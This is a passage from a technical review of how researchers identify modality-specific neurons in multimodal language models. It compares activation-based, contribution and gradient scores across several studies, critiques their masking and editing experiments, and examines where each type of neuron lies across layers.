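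Adding COCO to MSVD-QA raised the score on MSVD-QA from 0.32 to 0.52, slightly above the intact model's, so the new selection did no harm on that task. This is surprising because more samples should give a more reliable estimate of a neuron's importance, as Huang and colleagues expected. They suggest that COCO's fixed prompt is the cause, because repeating the same words in every sample makes it hard to tell which neurons matter for text. If so, the importance scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompts.

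### Which score finds the neurons that matter most

Huang and colleagues compared the scores and strategies on one task, probably TextVQA, since the intact model's score is again 0.90. A lower number means the selected neurons mattered more.

| Score | Uniform | LU-MA | LA-MU | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Maximum | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
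| Attn-K | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Attn-Q | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Mean and maximum | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | **0.17** |
| Mean, maximum and Attn-K | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Mean, maximum and Attn-Q | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| All five, equally weighted | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Probability did hardly better than picking neurons at random. This doesn't count against the entropy method, because Huang and colleagues ranked neurons by how often they fire, without comparing modalities. The maximum was the best single score. As expected, the attention scores match the mean to within 0.01 in every column, so they add almost nothing. Giving all five scores equal weight was one of the weakest options, at 0.86 to 0.90.

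The 0.17 is an outlier. The next lowest figure in the table is 0.66, and its neighbours in the same column are 0.89 and 0.84. It also affects which strategy looks best. Averaged over all ten scores and combinations that Huang and colleagues tried, the adaptive strategy is the lowest (0.80) with this cell included and the highest (0.87) without it. They favour LA-MU, which doesn't depend on the outlier. Each cell is a single figure with no measure of spread, so the measurement needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the 0.17.

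A handful of neurons could produce a jump like this. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025) ranked the neurons of LLaVA-1.5 7B by the size of their activations and switched them off one at a time. After the fifth, the model stopped producing meaningful text. On pictures of dogs, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 2.2 to about 8,800. The same five neurons caused the collapse for all ten kinds of object tested, while switching off five random neurons had a negligible effect. If Qwen2-VL has neurons like these, a small change in the scoring could add one to the selection and ruin the result. But Qwen2-VL may differ from LLaVA-1.5 7B. InstructBLIP, which is about the same size as LLaVA-1.5 7B, collapsed only after at least 1,200 neurons were switched off.

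### "Specific" means important, not exclusive

The method doesn't require a neuron to respond more strongly to one modality than the other, although Huang and colleagues call the selected neurons "modality-specific". It compares a neuron's image score only with other neurons' scores, not with its own text score. Suppose one neuron has a mean activation of 2 on both image and text tokens, and another has 0.5 on image tokens and 0 on text tokens. The first will rank high on both lists, while the second may not appear on either, even though it responds only to images.

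The masking results fit this reading. Switching off the neurons selected on video questions lowered the score on MMLU, which is text-only, from 0.69 to 0.44. Switching off the neurons selected on MMLU itself lowered it only to 0.59. Guessing would give about 0.25, so switching off the video-selected neurons removed more than half of the model's advantage over chance.

This doesn't prove that "video neurons" process text, because the selection also includes neurons that scored high on the words of the video questions. Masking only the neurons selected for video tokens and then running MMLU would be a cleaner test. Huang and colleagues masked modalities separately on COCO and found that performance fell further as they masked more modalities, but an image-captioning task can't show what those neurons do for text alone.

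The neurons selected on MMLU come closest to being specific. Switching them off lowered scores by 0.10 on MMLU, 0.03 on TextVQA and 0.01 on MSVD-QA, but it also lowered caption similarity by 0.09.

The damage was more clearly general in Qwen2-Audio, whose MMLU score fell from 0.40 to 0.01 when the neurons selected on recorded speech were switched off. A model that had only lost knowledge would still guess right about a quarter of the time, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers. Lu and colleagues likewise found that a collapsed model failed on text alone as well as on text with pictures. Neurons like these are important for every modality because the model can't write without them.

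Many of the most active neurons also seem to serve similar functions with and without images. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* found that text-only and vision-language models share more than half of their most active neurons during multi-step reasoning. Scores tied to a particular answer can give a different result. Fu and colleagues used contribution scores to select text and visual neurons in InstructBLIP and found almost no overlap between the two sets.

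### Scoring the difference between modalities

One remedy is to put the comparison into the score. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, did this for a practical purpose, which was to make a model forget certain facts whether a user asks about them with a picture or in words alone. They run the model on pictures with text and on text alone, and compare each neuron's mean absolute activation under the two conditions:

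$$I_{\text{abs}}=\frac{|\bar z_{\text{multi}}-\bar z_{\text{text}}|}{\bar z_{\text{multi}}+\bar z_{\text{text}}+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A neuron with means of 2 and 2 now scores 0, and one with 0.5 and 0 scores almost 1. The text-only runs contain no image, so attention can't mix image information into them. Like entropy, though, the score doesn't reflect scale or show which condition has the higher mean.

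The method adds three more scores. Two make the same kind of comparison, one using the number of inputs that activate the neuron and the other using its squared activations. The third measures how much the neuron's activations vary, but it adds the variation under the two conditions instead of comparing them. A neuron that varies widely in the same way under both conditions therefore scores high. This score has no upper limit, while the other three can't exceed 1, so it may dominate the total.

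The researchers divide each neuron's total on the facts to forget by its total on the facts to keep, and remove the neurons with the highest ratios from both the vision encoder and the backbone. They tested this on LLaVA-1.5 7B with multiple-choice questions about invented people. Removing 2% of neurons lowered accuracy on the people to forget from 49.2% to 38.4%, but on the people to keep only from 46.7% to 44.9%. Removing 10% lowered both to almost the same level, 34.8% and 34.2%. Choosing neurons by comparing their scores on two sets of data can therefore cause fairly selective damage when few neurons are removed. However, the damage is selective for particular people, and the method doesn't label neurons as visual or text.

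### Adding the effect on the model's answer

A large activation may have little effect on what the model writes. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MNAFT*, estimate that effect from the loss $L$, which measures how far the model is from the correct output. If setting a neuron's activation $h$ to zero changes the loss roughly in proportion to $h$, the size of the change is about

$$|\Delta L|\approx\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,h\right|$$

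The derivative $\partial L/\partial h$ measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in the activation. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a derivative of 0.01 scores 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, while one with an activation of 0.5 and a derivative of 0.4 scores 0.2. MINER's mean and maximum scores would both rank the first neuron higher. One backward pass through the model gives the derivatives for all neurons, but the estimate is less accurate when the loss doesn't change linearly with the activation.

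Modality Neuron-Aware Fine-tuning trains models to translate writing in pictures. Despite its name, it doesn't sort neurons by image and text tokens. Li and colleagues score neurons in both the vision encoder and the backbone on several translation tasks and keep the layers with the highest scores. Within those layers, they measure how much each neuron's score varies from task to task. They call neurons with little variation "language-agnostic" and the rest "language-specific". A preset ratio sets the split between the two groups, so the share of each type is again chosen in advance.

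The same formula could sort neurons by modality if one added up the products separately for image and text tokens. Unlike a score based on activations alone, this score would capture a neuron's effect on the answer through attention in later layers.

Li and colleagues then trained only the selected neurons, both language-specific and language-agnostic. On Chinese product pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025) scored 75.1 on METEOR, a measure of translation quality, compared with 68.5 after training the whole model. Training only the language-specific neurons gave 61.7, and training only the language-agnostic ones gave 51.8, so the language-specific neurons alone don't explain the advantage.

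The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers scored the neurons on the same 100 examples per task that they later used for testing. They argue that this is harmless because scoring doesn't change any weights. But the loss depends on the correct translations, so the test answers helped decide which neurons to train. The researchers also didn't compare their results with training a random selection of the same number of neurons, which would show how much of the gain comes from choosing these neurons rather than just training fewer.

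## Sorting neurons by their contribution to the output word

The contribution score measures how much a neuron directly raises the model's score for a given output word. Pan and colleagues applied it to vision-language models in November 2023, and several later studies built on it to label neurons as visual, text or multimodal.

### Splitting a word's score among the neurons

To choose the next word, the model scores every word in its vocabulary. It compares the residual stream vector at the last position, after the last layer, with a learned vector for each word, called the word's unembedding vector. A better match gives a higher score.

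Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is a sum:

$$h^L=h^0+\sum_{l}a^l+\sum_{l}m^l$$

Here $h^0$ is the vector that the last token starts with, and $a^l$ and $m^l$ are again the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network at layer $l$. The feed-forward output is also a sum, with one term for each neuron. If neuron $i$ has activation $o_i^l$ and output vector $w_i^l$, then $m^l=\sum_i o_i^l w_i^l$. Multiplying everything by the unembedding vector $u_t$ of a word $t$ gives that word's score:

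$$u_t\cdot h^L=u_t\cdot h^0+\sum_l u_t\cdot a^l+\sum_l\sum_i o_i^l\,(w_i^l\cdot u_t)$$

The last part contains one number per neuron, and this number is the contribution score:

$$s_{i,t}^l=o_i^l\,(w_i^l\cdot u_t)$$

A neuron's contribution to an output word is its activation times the match between its output vector and the word's unembedding vector. For example, suppose vectors have only three entries, "yellow" has the unembedding vector (1, 0, 2) and "red" has (1, 1, 0).

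| Neuron | Activation | Output vector | Score for "yellow" | Score for "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | (0.2, 0.1, 0.4) | 3 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 |
| B | 4 | (0.1, 0.5, −0.05) | 4 × 0 = 0 | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 |
| C | −2 | (−0.3, 0.2, −0.5) | −2 × −1.3 = 2.6 | −2 × −0.1 = 0.2 |

Neuron B has the largest activation but adds nothing to "yellow". Neuron C has a negative activation but still supports "yellow", because its output vector points away from that word and the model subtracts it.

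The sign reversal that complicates counts of positive activations in gated layers also doesn't affect this score, because the match with the word changes sign whenever the activation does. "Activation" here has to mean the product of gate and input, because the terms wouldn't add up to the word's score if they used the gate's output alone.

The contribution score has two limitations even as a measure of a neuron's direct effect. First, models like LLaVA normalise the final vector before comparing it with the words, but *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the study, omits this step from its derivation. Normalisation divides all the contributions at one position by the same number, which doesn't affect their order, but it also multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight, which can change the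 order. Second, probabilities depend on the differences between words' scores. A neuron that adds 2 to every word's score has a contribution score of 2 for "yellow" but doesn't make "yellow" any more likely.

### Effects through later layers

The contribution score leaves out a neuron's effects through other parts of the model. Suppose neuron D, in an early layer, has an output vector that doesn't match "yellow" at all, so its contribution score is 0. But D's output raises the activation of neuron A, in a later layer, from 1 to 3. Switching off D would lower the score of "yellow" by 2.

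The same applies to neurons that act at other positions, such as one that detects the shirt's colour at an image patch. Neurons score highly for writing the word at the last position, so the score tends to favour later layers. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang object to ranking neurons in isolation for a related reason: what a neuron writes depends on the paths information takes through the model, and these differ from task to task.

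Gradients include the indirect effects, at least approximately. The gradient version is the product that MNAFT uses, with the score $y_t$ of word $t$ in place of the loss:

$$g_{i,t}=o_i\,\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial o_i}$$

In the last layer, at the last position, a neuron affects the output word only directly. The derivative is then $w_i\cdot u_t$, apart from normalisation, and the two scores agree. In earlier layers they can differ greatly. For example, neuron D has a contribution score of 0, while the gradient would include its effect through A.

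### From gradients to contribution scores

The gradient version came first. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) used it to look for neurons that turn image input into words in GPT-J, a 2021 model trained only on text. They kept GPT-J's weights frozen. Their vision encoder was BEIT, which was trained without language. It turned each image into 196 vectors, and a single linear layer, trained on captions, projected them into GPT-J's input space.

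The choice of encoder matters because CLIP is trained on captions, so its vectors may already be organised in a way that suits language. With BEIT and a frozen GPT-J, only the linear layer had been trained to match pictures with words. Yet Schwettmann and colleagues found that this layer's output vectors didn't decode into words that describe the picture. They concluded that the translation into language happens inside GPT-J.

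To find the neurons responsible, Schwettmann and colleagues estimated each one's effect on the caption with a linear approximation and compared its output vector with the unembedding vectors to see which words it promotes. They also drew heatmaps of where in the image the top neurons were active. They reported that the neurons responded to particular image content and that changing their activations could remove a concept from the caption. GPT-J's weights had not been trained on images, so these neurons must have acquired their output vectors from text and later been activated by image inputs.

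Pan and colleagues wanted to score neurons without gradients, which take extra computation and memory. Their first version covered LLaVA and InstructBLIP (both 2023), and the final one added mPLUG-Owl2 (2023). The LLaVA model they studied has a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 backbone and receives 256 image tokens.

Pan and colleagues gave each model 1,000 photographs from Flickr with the instruction "Describe the image in few words." For every noun in the resulting caption, they computed each neuron's contribution score just before the model wrote that noun. They ranked the neurons from all layers together and called the top ones multimodal.

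Many of the results look sensible. For a snowy church, LLaVA's top neuron promotes "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". For the grass under a parked motorcycle, the top neuron promotes "grass", "woods" and "leaf". Other neurons are polysemantic, such as one of the top five for "motorcycle", which promotes "motor" along with "tennis", "hockey" and "basketball".

Some of the neurons have little to do with the object. When a noun consists of several tokens, the researchers score only the first, which for "toy" appears to be "to". In a caption about a figurine, the highest-scoring neuron for "toy", at 2.12, promotes variants of "to". The fourth, at 0.89, promotes "to", "into" and the Chinese character 到, which can mean "to", so it is probably related to the preposition.

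The third-ranked neuron, with a score of 1.10, promotes the digit 1, a hyphen and a line break. It was also the most active neuron on the church photograph. It seems to rank this high because of its very large activation, which can produce a high score even when the neuron only weakly matches a word.

### What Pan and colleagues' tests establish

As part of their evidence that their neurons represent the concepts in the picture, Pan and colleagues compared the ten words each neuron promotes most with the noun. On BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, their neurons in LLaVA scored 0.794, compared with 0.652 for neurons chosen by the gradient method and 0.236 for those with the largest activations. However, the contribution score already selects neurons for how well their output vectors match the noun, so words close to the noun will naturally appear among those they promote.

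The test of specificity has the same problem. LLaVA's top neurons averaged 3.549 for their highest-scoring word and 0.018 for a random word. Almost any neuron would show a difference in this direction, because the test compares its highest score with the score for an arbitrary word.

Some of the same neurons turn up for different pictures of the same thing. Across five photographs containing a dog, for example, more than 20% of the top 100 neurons in LLaVA were common to all five. In InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2 the figure was mostly above 40%. With the gradient method, it was mostly under 10% in LLaVA, under 30% in InstructBLIP and under 20% in mPLUG-Owl2. Some of this stability comes from the formula. The match $w_i\cdot u_t$ depends only on the neuron and the word, so only the activation can vary from one picture of a dog to another.

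Adding noise to the output weights of the top-ranked neurons for a word shows that they help the model write that word. LLaVA described one photograph as a tree with many branches and leaves against a blue sky. With noise in the top five neurons for "leaves", it wrote a fluent but odd caption that no longer mentioned leaves. With noise in the top five for "tree", it produced nonsense, while noise in five random neurons changed nothing. The top neurons might help just as much if the model were continuing a story about a tree, with no photograph.

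The heatmaps are the most direct evidence about images. In LLaVA, the top neurons for "hat" or "owl" are active mainly at the image patches that show the hat or the owl. The other two models don't arrange their image tokens in a square grid, so Pan and colleagues couldn't draw such maps for them. The LLaVA maps are only examples, and most of them average over many neurons.

Both groups therefore call a neuron multimodal because it helps turn a picture into a noun. Neither checked whether the neuron also contributes to that noun when the model receives text alone. That seems likely in GPT-J, which was trained on text. It is also plausible in LLaVA, but a high score in a captioning run doesn't establish it.

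### Neurons for words and neurons for generated images

Fang, Bi and colleagues, in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models*, extended the score from words to images that the model generates. They studied mainly GILL (2023), which can answer a request with both a sentence and an image. GILL's backbone is OPT, a text model. To produce an image, GILL passes OPT's final vector through a projector to Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

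Their method, NAM, is used to find "T-neurons", which contribute to a word such as "dog", and "I-neurons", which contribute to a dog in the generated picture. For a word $t$, NAM uses the same product as Pan and colleagues, $o_i\,(w_i\cdot u_t)$, but sets it to zero unless $t$ is the word whose score the neuron raises most.

A picture has no unembedding vector, so the researchers construct a substitute. A segmentation model finds the part of the generated image that shows the dog. A second tool estimates how much each entry of the backbone's final vector matters for that region. The estimates form a vector $r$, and the score becomes

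$$s_i=o_i\,(w_i\cdot r)$$

The segmentation step keeps out neurons that contribute to the lawn behind the dog.

Fang and colleagues recognise that these products miss effects through later layers. In place of gradients, they use a shortcut:

$$\hat s_i=\max\left\{\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\ \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}\right\}$$

Both sums run over all the neurons in the backbone. The first fraction is the neuron's share of the direct contributions, and the second is its share of activation, so a neuron with a small direct effect can still rank high if its activation is large.

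The shortcut is crude, because a large activation doesn't show that later layers use that activation for the dog. On one measure of how well the neurons' top words fit the input image, NAM's T-neurons scored 0.562, compared with 0.556 for neurons chosen by activation alone and 0.543 for those chosen by direct contribution alone. Each score has a spread of about 0.05, so NAM's gain is well within the noise.

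Fang and colleagues ran GILL on 1,000 photographs, asking for a similar image each time, and found that the two groups of neurons partially overlap. In two of their six published examples, the top T-neuron and the top I-neuron are the same. One of these examples is a horse, for which the shared neuron promotes "horse" and "horses". For a dog, the top neurons are different, although both promote words for dogs.

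The true overlap in function might be smaller or larger than the counted overlap. The activation share doesn't depend on the concept, so a neuron with very large activations could enter both groups without contributing specifically to either. On the other hand, two neurons that promote the same words count as different even if they have nearly the same function.

The names are easy to confuse with labels based on input. A T-neuron helps the model generate a word, and an I-neuron helps it generate an image. In these experiments the model received a picture in both cases, so a T-neuron might depend entirely on that picture. LLaVA can't have I-neurons because it generates only text.

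### Removing the object from the picture

Two methods from 2025 tie a neuron's label to the input by changing the picture. In *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, Sato and Takagi (2025) studied a version of MiniGPT-4 (2023) with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 backbone. They erased an object, such as a bear, from a photograph and filled the gap with plausible background. They ran the model on both versions and kept the neurons whose activation on at least one image token was sufficiently higher with the object present.

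The first filter can let in neurons that respond to the bear without contributing to the word "bear". The second filter removes these by multiplying each neuron's activation at each image token by the gradient of the score for "bear" and keeping only neurons for which the result exceeds another threshold.

To test the selection, Sato and Takagi added noise to the neurons' activations on the image tokens. They then measured how often the object disappeared from the new captions of pictures that contained it, and how often other objects remained in the new captions of other pictures.

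| Neurons chosen by | Target object suppressed | Other objects retained |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage filtering | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Gradient method | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Contribution score | 0.37 | 0.74 |

Sato and Takagi conclude that the neurons with high contribution scores aren't strongly related to any specific knowledge, but their version of the test puts that score at a disadvantage. Pan and colleagues compute the score at the last position, where the model generates the word, whereas Sato and Takagi averaged it over the image tokens and added the noise there too. Their test could therefore miss an important neuron that contributes to the word "bear" at the last position.

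The suppression figures can also be misleading, because they count a gibberish caption as successful suppression. Adding noise to the neurons chosen by the gradient method made the model caption a picture of a bear with a long string of the letter R. The researchers also set the thresholds by hand for each object. The large gap between two-stage filtering and the gradient method in retained objects is more informative, because gibberish captions lower the retention figure.

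Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, object that scores based on the next token can't handle concepts that take several tokens, such as "fire hydrant". They generated pictures of each concept with Stable Diffusion and used the generator's attention to locate the patches showing the concept. They replaced those patches with noise inside the vision encoder of LLaVA-NeXT (2024) or Janus-Pro (2025). They then compared each neuron's activation with and without the concept, averaged over the whole generated caption.

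For each picture, the method selects the 100 neurons with the largest difference. Each neuron's membership in the concept is scored from 0 to 1, and the score is higher if the neuron appears in this group for many pictures and with large differences. A neuron can belong to several concepts to different degrees. On average, a concept had 601 neurons in LLaVA-NeXT, or 0.17% of the total, and 847 in Janus-Pro.

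The comparison changes the caption as well as the image. In one example, LLaVA-NeXT described the original image as a dog swimming in the water and the altered one as water with ripples. A neuron that fires whenever the model writes "dog" would show a large difference between these captions, even if it weren't particularly sensitive to images. Making the model produce the same caption in both runs would remove this ambiguity.

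The neurons matter for answering questions about pictures. Wang and colleagues set the activations of the relevant neurons to zero. These made up less than 1% of all neurons and included some selected for question words such as "what" and "where". LLaVA-NeXT's performance on COCO-QA, a set of questions about photographs, fell by around 10%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. Neither this method nor two-stage filtering includes a test of how the neurons behave without a picture.

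### The same fact with and without a picture

Fu and colleagues made that comparison in DECODE, a June 2026 study on editing facts in a model. They found that an edited model sometimes gave the new answer when a question came with a picture but not when the same question was asked in words. They therefore looked at which neurons contribute to the answer under three conditions.

In an example about the singer Cher, the text-only question is "What is Cher's birth name?" The image condition pairs a photograph with the question "What is the original name of the person in the photo?" The combined condition includes both the photograph and the name. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, rewrote an existing set of questions into these forms.

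For each condition, Fu and colleagues computed contribution scores at the last position and took the top 50, 100 or 1,000 neurons in the backbone. They call the three sets text neurons, visual neurons and multimodal neurons. A multimodal neuron ranks high when both cues are present, but doesn't have to under the other two conditions.

In InstructBLIP, the text and visual sets overlapped by 0.018 for the top 50 neurons and 0.022 for the top 1,000. If these figures are shares of each set, the top-1,000 sets had 22 neurons in common. Two random sets of 1,000 from the backbone's 352,256 neurons would share about three, so the overlap is above chance but very small. The visual and multimodal sets overlapped by about 0.93.

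The overlap is also small compared with the overlap when only the picture changes. Pan and colleagues found that InstructBLIP mostly kept more than 40% of its top 100 neurons across five different photographs of the same thing. If the text and image conditions score the same answer word, the match between each neuron and that word is the same in both, so the difference must come from the activations at the last position. Removing the picture evidently changes these activations far more than replacing it with another.

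Fu and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the same knowledge in separate pathways for text and for images. One of their examples suggests another explanation. The question is which country Angora rabbits come from. With text alone, InstructBLIP's top neuron promotes "England", "Australia" and "Germany". With the photograph, the top neuron promotes "hole", "golf" and "course", and that neuron still ranks first when the question also names the breed.

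A golf neuron probably doesn't store a rabbit's country of origin. The model may have failed to recognise the breed, or the photograph may have shifted its activations in some general way. Fu and colleagues describe a similar failure with birds. When species look alike, the top visual neurons can be generic ones unrelated to the fact. The top text neurons can also be misleading. For a warbler, the top one promotes words that start like "warbler", including "Ward" and "Walker".

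The editing results also fit poorly with separate visual and text stores. Changing only InstructBLIP's visual neurons led the model to give the new answer to 86.7% of the text-only questions. Two sets of neurons can share few members and still influence the same answers, because the contribution score reflects only each neuron's direct effect.

Results from the other two models show how much the sorting depends on architecture and training. In Qwen-VL (2023), the text and visual sets overlapped by around 0.3, more than ten times as much as in InstructBLIP. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, Fu and colleagues call the overlap "remarkably low". In the rabbit example, the same LLaVA neuron ranks first in both the text and multimodal sets, and it promotes "country" and "nations". The top visual neuron promotes "Norwegian", "Turkish" and "Swedish". At least for this question, the combined condition resembles the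 text condition in LLaVA and the image condition in InstructBLIP.

Differences in wording could explain part of the gap between text and images. The Cher questions use "birth name" in one condition and "original name" in the other, and the score uses activations at the end of the prompt, which such changes can affect. Three annotators found most of the questions accurate, but accurate questions can still differ in wording between conditions.

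Wording is unlikely to be the main cause, though. In the rabbit example, both questions ask for the "country of origin" and differ only in how they refer to the animal. The combined condition names the subject, as the text condition does, yet its neurons in InstructBLIP are almost the same as those of the image condition. The same questions also produced a much larger overlap in Qwen-VL.

A better control would add a blank or unrelated picture to the same text-only question. If InstructBLIP's top neurons then changed as much as they do with the right photograph, the presence of image tokens alone would explain the result. If they stayed the same, the content of the photograph would have to be responsible.

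Pan and colleagues' captioning prompt includes a picture but doesn't name anything in it, so it corresponds to Fu and colleagues' image condition. The neurons that Pan and colleagues call multimodal would therefore be visual neurons in DECODE.

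## Where each type lies across the layers

A layer profile is the number of neurons of a given type in each layer. The published profiles disagree, in one case even for the same score and nominally the same model. In the table, "early" or "shallow" layers are near the input, and "late", "high" or "deep" layers are near the output.

| Study | Model | Criterion | Neurons kept | Where they lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
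| Xu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023), InternVL 2.5 8B (2024) | strongest responses | about 10,000 per type | visual and text: early and middle; multimodal: high |
| *MINER* | Qwen2-VL, Qwen2-Audio (2024) | importance score | 2% of all neurons | mostly shallow, a few in the final layers |
| Pan and colleagues | LLaVA 13B, InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl2 (2023) | contribution score for caption nouns | top 50, 100 or 1,000 per photograph | mostly high |
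| Fu and colleagues | InstructBLIP 7B (2023) | contribution score for answers | top 50, 100 or 1,000 per condition | text: deep; visual and multimodal: shallower |
| Fu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 7B, Qwen-VL 7B (2023) | contribution score for answers | top 50, 100 or 1,000 per condition | deep under all three conditions |

Xu and colleagues label a neuron by the samples that activate it most strongly. They found the same pattern across the layers of LLaVA and InternVL 2.5, an open assistant with a different encoder and backbone, so the pattern is probably not specific to one model. Results differ most between *MINER*, which finds its neurons mostly near the input, and Pan and colleagues, who find theirs mostly near the output. Much of this difference comes from how the two papers score neurons.

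### One photograph, three rankings

Pan and colleagues applied three criteria to a photograph of a snowy church. The table below lists the layers of the top three neurons for "church", in order of rank. Layers are numbered from 0, so the last layer is 39 in this LLaVA model and 31 in the other two.

| Model | Contribution score | Gradient method | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 13B | 31, 34, 39 | 24, 9, 20 | 39, 24, 39 |
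| InstructBLIP | 29, 27, 21 | 28, 4, 17 | 31, 31, 31 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 25, 29, 31 | 15, 19, 13 | 31, 31, 31 |

All nine neurons with high contribution scores lie in the upper half of their model. The gradient method also counts effects that pass through later layers. The neurons it selects range from layer 4 to layer 28 and lie near the middle on average.

This is only one photograph, and most of the neurons the gradient method picks promote words unrelated to a church, so some of the spread may be noise. But in mPLUG-Owl2, the neuron it picks in layer 13 promotes "church", and the one in layer 19 promotes "snow" and "winter". The middle layers therefore do contain relevant neurons, which the contribution score ranks below later ones.

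The contribution score includes only what a neuron adds directly to the word's score, so it understates the contribution of early neurons, which act mainly through later layers.

Activation size adds to the bias because the contribution score multiplies activation by the match with the word, and eight of the nine most active neurons in the table are in the last layer. A last-layer neuron with an activation of 6 and a match of 0.5 scores 3. A middle-layer neuron with an activation of 1.5 and a match of 1.5 scores 2.25, although it fits the word three times as well.

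Text-only models show a similar pattern. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) cites work that found fact-related neurons concentrated in the top layers of BERT, a 2018 text model. It also cites Yu and Ananiadou (2024), who found that shallow feed-forward layers enhance features while neurons in deep layers enhance the prediction. So a neuron's position in a late layer is weak evidence about how a model handles images.

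Fang and colleagues combine the direct contribution with activation size, so their ranking has the biases of both. For a picture of a girl on a horse, their top neuron for the word "horse" is in layer 23 of GILL's 32-layer backbone. For the same picture, the neurons found using a gradient score, an activation score and a test of each neuron's causal effect were in layers 28, 30 and 27 respectively, so the gradient score did not favour earlier layers in this example.

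Pan and colleagues' profile also depends on how they count. They ran 1,000 photographs and counted each neuron once, however many photographs it ranked high for. A layer where the same ten neurons rank high for every photograph therefore gets a count of ten, while a layer where a different neuron ranks high for each photograph gets 1,000. The profile shows how many different neurons rank high in each layer, which may not match how much the layer contributes to a typical caption.

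### What the early and middle peaks can show

Xu and colleagues plot only the top 3% of neurons for each type in LLaVA, or about 10,000 of 352,256. An even spread over the 32 layers would put about 330 neurons of each type in each layer. If a high layer had 1,500 of the plotted multimodal neurons, the curve would show a tall peak there, but those neurons would make up only 14% of the layer's 11,008. Most of the layer could still be text neurons or neurons with no clear type.

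Taking the same number of neurons for each type also hides how common each type is. A rare type's top 10,000 may include borderline cases, while a common type's may all be clear ones. The curves can show that clear multimodal neurons lie in higher layers than clear visual neurons, but not the makeup of each layer. That would require labeling every neuron in the layer and plotting the share of each type.

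The rise of multimodal neurons with depth is also ambiguous. Higher layers may contain more neurons that recognise a concept whether it appears as an image or as text, or attention may have moved more image information into the text tokens by those layers.

The shallow peak in *MINER* comes from ranking neurons from different layers together, which is risky if activations differ in size between layers. If typical activations are 2 in one layer and 0.5 in another, a neuron that reaches 1.5 in the second layer is three times as active as its neighbours but still ranks below a typical neuron in the first. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of neuron clusters by standardising scores within each layer.

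Activation size can't explain all the profiles in the same way, though. Pan and colleagues found the largest activations in the last layer, while *MINER* selects mostly shallow neurons. The two studies use different models, and Pan and colleagues looked only at the last token position, whereas *MINER* uses all the tokens of a modality. *MINER*'s scores also include how often a neuron fires, which can raise the score of a neuron with small activations on many tokens.

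The most important neurons may not be in the shallow layers, even though scores are highest there. In the masking experiments in *MINER*, with maximum activation as the score, masking equal numbers of neurons in every layer lowered performance from 0.90 to 0.66, while letting the number vary by layer lowered it only to 0.85. If the most important neurons were concentrated in the layers with the highest scores, spreading the selection evenly should have done less damage. The two strategies differed by only 0.02 with mean activation as the score, so the evidence is thin, but it doesn't support the idea that the most important neurons are in the shallow layers.

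The study concludes that different modalities converge mainly in the lower layers, but its plots of Qwen2-Audio suggest that they continue to align in later layers. The plots show the tokens at several depths using t-SNE, which reduces long vectors to points on a two-dimensional map. With increasing depth, some audio tokens extend towards the text tokens in what the researchers call tentacles. Distances on such maps can mislead, so the plots are not conclusive.

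### The exception of InstructBLIP

The contribution score is generally higher for neurons in late layers. Fu and colleagues used this score and still found visual neurons in shallower layers of InstructBLIP than text neurons. That bias can't explain a difference between conditions within one model. In LLaVA and Qwen-VL, the top-scoring neurons were mostly in deep layers whether or not the question came with a picture.

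Fu and colleagues attribute the difference between InstructBLIP and LLaVA to architecture. InstructBLIP connects its vision encoder to the backbone through a Q-Former, a small network that condenses the picture into a fixed number of vectors, and they argue that this brings visual information in early. LLaVA uses a simple projector, which they describe as late fusion that delays mixing picture and words until the final reasoning stages.

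LLaVA's image tokens, like InstructBLIP's, enter the backbone before its first layer, and attention can mix them with the question from that layer on, so the projector doesn't delay the mixing. The Q-Former may still matter because of what its vectors contain, but comparing the two models doesn't isolate its effect, because they also differ in training.

Failed recognition is another possible cause. Fu and colleagues note that generic neurons can rank high when a picture is hard to identify, and that these neurons often lie in shallower layers. If InstructBLIP often failed to recognise the subject, its visual neurons would shift towards shallower layers. Plotting the neurons separately for correctly and incorrectly answered questions would test this.

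The downward shift in InstructBLIP appears only across many neurons, not in the rabbit example. In that example, InstructBLIP's top text neuron, which promotes country names, and its top visual neuron, which promotes "golf", are both in layer 20. In LLaVA, the top visual neuron is in layer 28, above the top text neuron in layer 24.

Pan and colleagues, using the same score with a picture present, found neurons mostly in the high layers of InstructBLIP. The task may explain this. They scored nouns that the model was already about to write, such as "church", whereas a question about a rabbit's country of origin requires the model to recognise the breed and then recall a fact about it. The layer profile can therefore change with the task even when the score stays the same.

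### When the picture reaches the question

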